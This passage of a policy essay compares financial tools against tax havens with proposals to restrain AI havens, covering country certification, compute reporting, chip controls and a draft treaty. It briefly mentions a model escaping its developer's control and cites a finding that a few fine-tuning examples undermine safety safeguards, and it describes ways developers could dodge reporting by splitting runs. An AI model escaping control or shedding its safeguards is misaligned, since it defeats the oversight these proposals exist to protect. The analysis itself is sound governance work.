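Even binding rules rarely apply to the companies that build the models. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions requires developers to have their models evaluated. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide rules that require developers to assess risks. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Korea's threshold is 10²⁶, and a model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls into the EU's strictest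 category but not Korea's.

Governments can control companies without binding law. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey". The survey also omits most small financial havens, because Schwab and colleagues chose places with some weight in AI policy.

Few AI rules are in force, so developers have little reason to relocate, just as a saver who pays no tax at home has no reason to open a secret account abroad. The lack of migration so far is therefore weak evidence about what developers would do under strict rules. Proposals to prevent AI havens have come before the havens themselves, whereas FATF and the OECD had to deal with havens that already existed.

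### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country had written agreed safety standards into its law and whether its regulator could enforce them. They compare this with the grades FATF gives countries for results.

Companies would deal mainly with their own country's regulator. This is meant to reassure states with leading laboratories, which do not want a monitoring body to give rivals access to their technology. Under one version of the standards, a developer would need a licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁴ operations to train, and would have to describe the data, hardware and training method before training began. A country with too few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its companies.

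Member states would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified country. If a German carmaker designed its brakes with AI run in an uncertified haven, other members would refuse the cars, so the carmaker would have a strong reason to change suppliers. Members could also stop exporting specialised chips to the haven.

The trade restrictions draw more on aviation than on finance. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries meet international safety standards, and it can bar a country's airlines from flying to the United States if the country falls short. FATF usually leaves it to banks to respond when a country fails to meet its standards.

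Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only countries that impose the restrictions themselves. In 2000, OECD members could decline to punish havens without penalty. Under this proposal, a member that declined would lose its own certificate, and with it free access to the other members' markets. Enforcement would no longer depend on coordination, because members could avoid it only by acting together.

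They accept that such a strong agreement would be harder to launch, that if an important market left, others might follow, and that software is harder to control than physical goods. The scheme would cover only civilian AI, so a government could still build military or intelligence systems outside it.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Governments enlisted banks against money laundering because it is hard to move large sums without them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar argument for enlisting compute providers, the companies that own large data centres and often rent out the machines. It cites banks' duties under the money-laundering rules as a precedent.

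"Governing Through the Cloud", a 2024 paper, proposes that compute providers protect models from theft, keep records of who uses how much computing power, check customers' identities and activities, and cut off customers that break the rules. Using billing records and basic data on how its machines are working, a provider can probably distinguish a training run from a model that is answering users, and estimate how many operations the run has used, without reading the customer's code. A large training run typically keeps thousands of linked chips busy for weeks, while a chatbot's load rises and falls over the day as people use it. But without access to the customer's code and data, the provider could not tell what data the customer was training on or whether it had tested the model for dangerous abilities.

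President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rules.

Some leading developers own their data centres. Heim and colleagues propose applying the same duties to them, so that a developer could not avoid the duties by calling its computing internal. But the developer would be reporting on itself, as some families' investment companies do under the Common Reporting Standard.

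Heim and colleagues say that many countries need to adopt the scheme, since otherwise AI work would move to places with less oversight. Other governments may worry about privacy and about an American company keeping records on their firms. The November 2026 rule introduces part of the idea by making it important to know who ultimately owns a data centre's customers. But the rule concerns customers' nationality, not whether their models are dangerous.

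### Countries that stay outside

Trager and colleagues assume that developers will keep building more powerful models under supervision. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop that work until it can be done safely, which could take decades. They fear that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, so a single haven that built one would defeat their plan.

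The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared data centre, open to inspection. The coalition would also restrict research that could make smaller training runs more powerful.

The treaty would apply to countries that never joined it:

- Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips or the equipment to make them. Even other advanced chips, a class that includes those in ordinary phones and laptops, would need the coalition's authorisation.
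- Only members could own or run AI chips that might lead to superintelligence if nobody supervised them.
- The treaty would encourage members to look for dangerous AI work in non-member countries, using satellites and other intelligence.
- If members had credible evidence of such work, they could use trade sanctions, freeze assets and ban visas. As a last resort they could sabotage the computers, seize them or destroy them by military force.

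A member could leave with twelve months' notice. During that time it would have to hand over or disable its large groups of chips, and it would still face the same threat of force after it left.

The proposed treaty takes little from finance apart from sanctions and asset freezes. It is modeled mainly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and it cites the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear centrifuges and the 2025 air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites as precedents for the use of force. It would forbid members to use such an attack to take territory or change a government, and require them to stop once the danger was over. Countries that joined would get security and access to AI computing for permitted uses.

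The United States and China would run the coalition at first, each with a veto. Other members could suggest amendments, but only the governing council could adopt them. Small states would therefore have less say than havens have in the OECD's wider group on tax, which decides by consensus. Scher and colleagues say the political will for such a treaty does not exist and suggest starting with smaller steps to build trust.

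### The Paris Call

Governments have so far agreed to much less. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised to have outsiders test AI systems "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

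The United States and China, where companies build most of the world's leading models, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The American companies that signed did so without their government. A company's promise has the small advantage of applying wherever the company trains its models, while a national law may stop at the border. But because the signers have not agreed on a common limit, they have no standard for judging another country's rules too lax.

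## Which financial mechanisms could constrain AI havens, and at what cost to small states

Each of the financial tools needs a rule that a country can break, and the Paris Call sets none. Suppose the large states agreed that outside experts must test any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations before its developer uses or sells it. One country refuses to adopt this rule, and a developer trains an untested model there. No government has used the financial tools against such a country, so any prediction of how they would work has to rest on the record of the financial campaigns and on untried proposals.

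Each tool's chances of success depend on what the haven needs from other states, whether the activity leaves traces, how much of the activity can escape before the tool fails, how fast the tool works, and who gets an exemption. The amount that can escape matters most because it determines how well the tool has to do on the other four factors.

### How much leakage is too much

Automatic reporting closed about 70% of the gap for Danes' personal accounts. This was a success because each krone recovered is worth having even if others stay hidden. Similarly, a rule that shut down 70% of the AI services that write fraudulent messages would probably reduce losses to fraud. But a single model that helped a terrorist group make a biological weapon, or that escaped its developer's control, could do most of the damage that a rule against such models is meant to prevent.

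A rule that some countries evade can still delay AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause on its own would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese halt without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years. Improvements in training efficiency suggest a similar delay. If the computing operations needed to reach a given ability fall by two thirds every year, a haven with a tenth of the leading developers' computing power could match today's best models in about two years.

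Once copies of a model have spread, no tool can bring them back. Safeguards inside the model offer little protection. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, were enough to undermine them. To guard against the worst harms, a tool therefore has to work before or during training.

### Listing, and who would play the part of the banks

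FATF's lists rely on banks, which fear punishment for dealing with the countries on them. A list of AI havens could not rely on banks, so it would need some other group of companies with the same fear.

Chip sellers come closest, because a haven cannot make advanced chips and very few companies can. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

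American law also gives chip sellers a duty like a bank's. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a seller is responsible for what happens after a resale only if it knows that the reseller means to divert the chips. But warning signs oblige the seller to ask questions, and it cannot protect itself by choosing not to look. A public list of AI havens could become such a warning sign, although today's rules concern forbidden destinations and users, not untested models. A seller would then have to ask why a new company in a listed country wanted 12,800 chips, much as a London bank asks a Kenyan company for extra documents.

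However, chip sellers have less control than banks. A few big distributors sell many of the chips to small resellers around the world that are hard to monitor. A chip seller can also only refuse the next order, whereas a bank can close an account at any time.

Cloud companies could refuse to build data centres in a listed country or serve customers there. Gomes reports that 39 countries host public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres where cloud companies rent out machines, and only 30 of them offer AI chips. Most small states have no cloud region to lose, so withdrawing service would mainly hurt ordinary users.

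Insurers might charge more for a data centre that other states could sanction or seize, which would make it harder to finance. Deterring investors with a blacklist is less promising. Kudrle found no consistent effect of the first blacklist on the money in havens, and an investor looking for a place without safety rules could even use a blacklist to find one.

A bad reputation might move some governments even if these companies did nothing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes continuous reviews that would link violations to a country's international reputation, partly modeled on the World Trade Organization's trade policy reviews. But for most of the 1990s, embarrassment in front of other FATF members did not persuade Austria to abolish its anonymous passbooks. A list of AI havens would probably need to be backed by legal penalties for companies that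 supply the havens, and governments would have to enact those penalties first.

### Monaco's 28 months

Monaco spent 28 months on the grey list, and AI models can improve substantially in that time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

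At that pace, the time horizon doubles nearly eight times in 28 months, growing more than 200-fold. The best public models can now do tasks of up to 27 hours. If the trend held and a country listed today got off the list as quickly as Monaco did, models would by then be able to do about three years of full-time work in one task.

The rate at which AI time horizons double looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with more allowance for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. At that rate, Monaco's 28 months would contain between seven and nine doublings. The lengths of the horizons are less certain, and one kind of error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

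Whether the trend describes ordinary work is more doubtful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, estimates of task length based on METR's trend were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. Real progress during a listing like Monaco's could therefore be far less than 200-fold, but even a tenth of that growth would make an action plan out of date before the country had finished it.

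Pressure can work faster than it did in Monaco. Seven of the fifteen governments on FATF's first list passed new laws within four months, or about one doubling, though enforcement took years. States can also cut off access first and negotiate afterwards. When an airliner crashed in the Sinai desert in 2015, shortly after leaving Sharm el Sheikh, Britain stopped its flights to that airport within days. Trager and colleagues use this example to show how aviation safety works.

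The American rule on data centres abroad came late but took effect quickly. According to Morrison Foerster, the government filed it on 16 November 2026 and it took effect three days later, but by then the chip controls that Chinese laboratories were getting round were four years old. A list of AI havens would probably need a similar measure ready in advance, so that chip exports to a country could stop as soon as it was listed and resume when it passed the required law.

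### Reporting large training runs

A large training run is easier to notice than a bank account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the traces a run leaves, including billing records, customer identity checks and a long, steady draw of electricity. Infrared cameras can also detect the heat of an undeclared data centre.

An AI version of the Common Reporting Standard could use these traces in four steps. No government has proposed this exact scheme, but published proposals contain most of its parts.

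1. A data-centre operator checks who a customer is and who ultimately owns it before renting out a large number of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have operators refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone they cannot verify.
2. The operator estimates from its own records whether the customer is training a model, and how many operations the run will use.
3. It reports every run above a threshold to the government of the country where the data centre stands.
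4. That government forwards the report to the country where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

Suppose a Canadian developer rents 12,800 chips in Malaysia. The operator reports the run to Malaysia, which sends the report to Canada whether or not Canada already suspects anyone. Canada then asks the developer for its test results.

Even exchange on request might work better for AI than it did for tax. A French inspector could not know which of millions of taxpayers had a Swiss account, but Belfield thinks regulators could concentrate on the 5 to 10 largest companies. A home state could ask other governments about each of them, though it would still miss a developer it had never heard of.

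The banking record suggests where automatic reports would fall short.

If operators reported once a year, as banks do, the developer could finish the model on the 12,800 chips in three months and copy it abroad before Canada received a report. The United States already requires certain approved data centres abroad to keep inventories of their chips and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald describe. A three-month run could still fit between two of those reports, so operators would have to report before a run began.

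Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks can ignore some company accounts below $250,000. A developer could likewise split a training run by renting 1,280 chips from each of ten operators, each of which would see only 10²⁵ operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training is harder to recognise when it is spread across providers. Canada could add the ten reports together, but only if the reporting threshold was well below the limit on untested models.

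**Self-reporting.** Developers that own their data centres would report on themselves, and self-reporting was the largest gap in the leaked Isle of Man files.

**Weak penalties.** Malaysia would have little reason to punish a data-centre operator for a poor report to Canada, just as Singapore has little reason to punish a bank for a poor report to Denmark, and punishing the operator might drive away a big investor. The United States solved this problem for bank accounts with FATCA's 30% tax. The nearest equivalent for data centres would be to stop selling chips to operators that fail to report. Belfield suggests making chip imports depend on a certified system of regulation.

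In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say that, to fool inspectors, the men filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial numbers, and one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest a way to check a chip's location without a visit. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than about 300 kilometres from the server. The check does not show what the chip is being used for.

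They also argue that a check is worth having even if people can evade it, provided it makes evasion more expensive. This is a good argument when applied to most evaders, but a weaker one when applied to a government or a very rich developer that cares more about the model than the cost.

Finally, a report is useful only if the home state has a law to apply. A developer could move its headquarters to a country without such a law, just as some savers buy a second passport to mislead their banks.

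### A top-up rule for safety

Under the global minimum tax, a haven gains nothing by taxing companies below the minimum rate, because other countries collect the difference. An AI safety rule could work similarly. The developer's home state would first apply any test the haven had left out. If the home state did not, the states where the developer sells its product would refuse the product until it passed. A haven that adopted the rule could run the test itself, and the other states would accept the result, as they accept a domestic top-up tax.

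Suppose the test takes two months and costs $5 million, and a Canadian developer trains its model in a haven to avoid it. Canada requires the test anyway, or, if Canada has no such law, the European Union requires it before the developer can sell there. Either way, the developer pays the $5 million and waits two months, on top of the cost of moving. Even the last haven to hold out therefore can't save developers time or money on the test if they want customers in large markets.

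The EU's AI Act already works partly in this way. The approach also answers the common argument that regulation will drive AI development to places with little oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that OpenAI has warned of such "regulatory arbitrage", but doubts that safety rules are so burdensome. If the rule applies in every large market, a developer cannot avoid it by moving, whether or not it is a heavy burden.

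A haven has less incentive to adopt safety testing than to adopt the minimum tax. A haven that charges the top-up tax keeps the money, while safety testing brings in fees at best and requires the haven to find experts who can do it. So even though the rule would remove the haven's reason to refuse testing, the haven would gain little by agreeing. The states that enforce the rule also earn nothing from it, and their own companies go without a product that competitors elsewhere may be using.

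Timing is a more serious difference, because a tax office can collect an unpaid bill two years late, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Before any sale, the developer could use the untested model internally, or someone could steal it. Belfield suggests that governments should require notice of the largest training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually their approval. A home state can demand this from its own companies, but a state that only buys the product usually learns about the model after training, so the backstop is weakest against the worst harms.

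The rule would not reach a model trained by the haven's own government, because there would be no foreign parent company to regulate and the government might never sell anything. A developer that gave its model away would also have no sales to block.

The comparison below is an inference from the financial record, apart from the exemption for American buyers of chips, which is already in force.

| | Listing | Automatic reporting | Top-up rule |
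|---|---|---|---|
| What the haven depends on | Foreign chips, insurance and finance | New chips for its data centres | Access for its developers to large markets |
| Traces | The haven's laws are public, its training runs are not | Bills, electricity and heat | A product on sale |
| Main leak | Chips already delivered | Split runs and self-reporting | State projects, free downloads and use inside the company |
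| Speed | Months for new laws, years for enforcement | Days, if operators report before a run | Before sale, but usually after training |
| Likely to escape | Large states | Developers that own data centres | States that can block chips or trade in return |

The three tools would work best together. The home state would learn of a run from reports in time to demand a test, and the threat of losing chips would give operators a reason to report. Only the limit on chips would have much effect against a state project.

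### Would the work just move elsewhere?

When treaties exposed accounts in some havens, much of the money moved to others. Gomes expects something similar if states restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative. Users would turn to unofficial channels and providers outside Western rules, where nobody can see what they do. Between October 2024 and May 2025, one network smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, or about 5,000 chips at the price of an H100. In one data centre, they could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in less than eight months.

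Moving AI work is still harder than moving a deposit. A bank customer could send money from Zurich to Hong Kong with one instruction, while a developer has to find thousands of connected chips and the electricity to run them. All public cloud regions with AI chips are in 30 countries, so an agreement among those countries would cover them, but not private data centres. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that many places should adopt data-centre taxes together, because otherwise the taxes encourage companies to move their computing.

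States can also make supervised services more attractive. Gomes recommends subsidised access to monitored cloud services, and expects this to keep a larger share of users where auditors can see them, but not those who are deliberately hiding. In Denmark, many people declared their accounts once hiding them became risky, which suggests that the approach could work for AI users who would benefit from legal access.

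Neither a wider agreement nor a supervised service deals with small models. If the number of chips needed for a dangerous model keeps falling, the work can move to places that no operator reports on. Belfield accepts that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the case for controlling chips. The risk of work moving elsewhere is therefore a stronger objection to relying on these tools for decades than for the next few years.

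### The states that could exempt themselves

The United States stayed out of the Common Reporting Standard and won an exemption for its companies from most of the minimum tax. A similar exemption from an AI rule would leave out most of the activity. According to estimates that Gomes cites, the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China has about 15%. If neither accepted the rule, it would cover only about a tenth of that computing power.

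The American chip rule of November 2026 already treats buyers unequally. A Malaysian company needs a licence to buy advanced chips for a data centre in Malaysia, while an American company buying them for its own data centre there does not. The exemption does not require American companies to test their models, although the American government can argue that it can supervise them more easily.

The EU argues more convincingly that it can leave its members off its tax blacklist because they already have to obey EU law. Similarly, the United States and China could reasonably ask to stay off a list of AI havens if they enforced the same limit at home and let others check. Otherwise, the campaign would mainly protect the leading developers from new competitors.

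Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without the two countries, so it has to give them a special position. That is a practical reason to let them lead but not to exempt them, and the draft treaty binds both. It would be sensible for the large states to limit their own developers first. The OECD threatened Vanuatu before reaching an agreement with Switzerland, and the havens used this against the OECD for years.

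### What small states could lose

Most small states would give up very little by agreeing not to host dangerous AI training, because few of them could host it. No small haven earns nearly as much from untested AI models as the British Virgin Islands earns from financial services. Small states would also benefit from the agreement, since a catastrophe elsewhere could reach them too, whereas a tax haven gets no such benefit when France collects more tax.

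Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have more to lose because data centres bring them investment. Even for them, requiring tests before release would cost far less than banning training.

The larger danger for the smallest states is losing ordinary AI services. Suppose a cloud company earns $200,000 a year from customers in a Pacific country and keeps $40,000 as profit. If the country is put on a list and the extra checks cost $50,000 a year, the company will do better by leaving. Hospitals, schools and shops would lose the service, although none of them has trained a model. Small countries lost their correspondent banks this way, and a local company can't easily replace a foreign cloud provider either.

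Chip rules could also reach too far, as the draft treaty would by controlling the chips in phones and laptops. Gomes adds that poorer countries often depend on models they can download and run on ordinary machines, because they have no AI chips. If other states banned such models, these countries would depend even more on a few foreign companies.

Small states would have little say in these measures. The United States alone wrote the chip rule that names five other countries, and only the United States and China would sit on the draft treaty's first council. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* notes that rich countries' dominance over the rules makes compliance more expensive for countries that come later, and proposes formal hearings before decisions.

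### Safeguards that finance suggests

An AI rule could exempt countries without a large data centre, much as the minimum tax exempts smaller corporate groups and FATF now gives the poorest countries low priority. Trager and colleagues suggest licences for data centres with more than about 1,000 chips. At H100 speed, 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only about twelve days to reach 10²⁴. The right chip threshold therefore depends on the limit set on training compute, and it would have to fall as training became more efficient. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* also warns that companies restructure to stay just under a threshold, which is another reason to add up reports from different operators.

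**Help with compliance.** An AI regulator would cost Niue as much per person as a financial intelligence unit, so Niue would need an international monitoring service like the one Trager and colleagues propose. Island states are already paying jointly for a replacement provider in case they lose their last correspondent bank. They could arrange a cloud provider of last resort in the same way, though nobody has proposed one.

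**Deadlines for lifting restrictions.** Vanuatu was still on the EU's money-laundering list eight and a half years after FATF cleared it. Even rich Monaco had to wait. Two weeks after FATF's decision, Tanti (2026) asked in *Monaco celebrates FATF grey list exit, but EU restrictions remain. Why?* when the EU would follow. An AI agreement could require each member to lift its restrictions within 30 days of a successful inspection, unless it published new evidence. Listings could also expire after a year unless members voted to renew them, so that inaction would remove a small state from the list rather than keep it there.

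The minimum tax falls on the company, while a blacklist can slow every payment to the country. Restrictions on an AI haven could be similarly narrow, covering large orders of chips but not phones, laptops or ordinary cloud services. Governments would need to tell cloud companies clearly what is exempt and protect those that stay, because FATF's advice against cutting off whole classes of customers did not stop banks from leaving.

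**Equal rules for large states.** The same inspectors could apply the same tests to California as to Malaysia and publish both results. Trager and colleagues would give countries without leading developers seats on the organisation's board. They also warn that consensus tends to favour powerful states. This happened when 147 countries approved the American exemption from the minimum tax. A right to appeal to independent judges before a listing took effect might protect a small state better. Large states would probably resist this safeguard most, because it is the only one that would limit their own actions.
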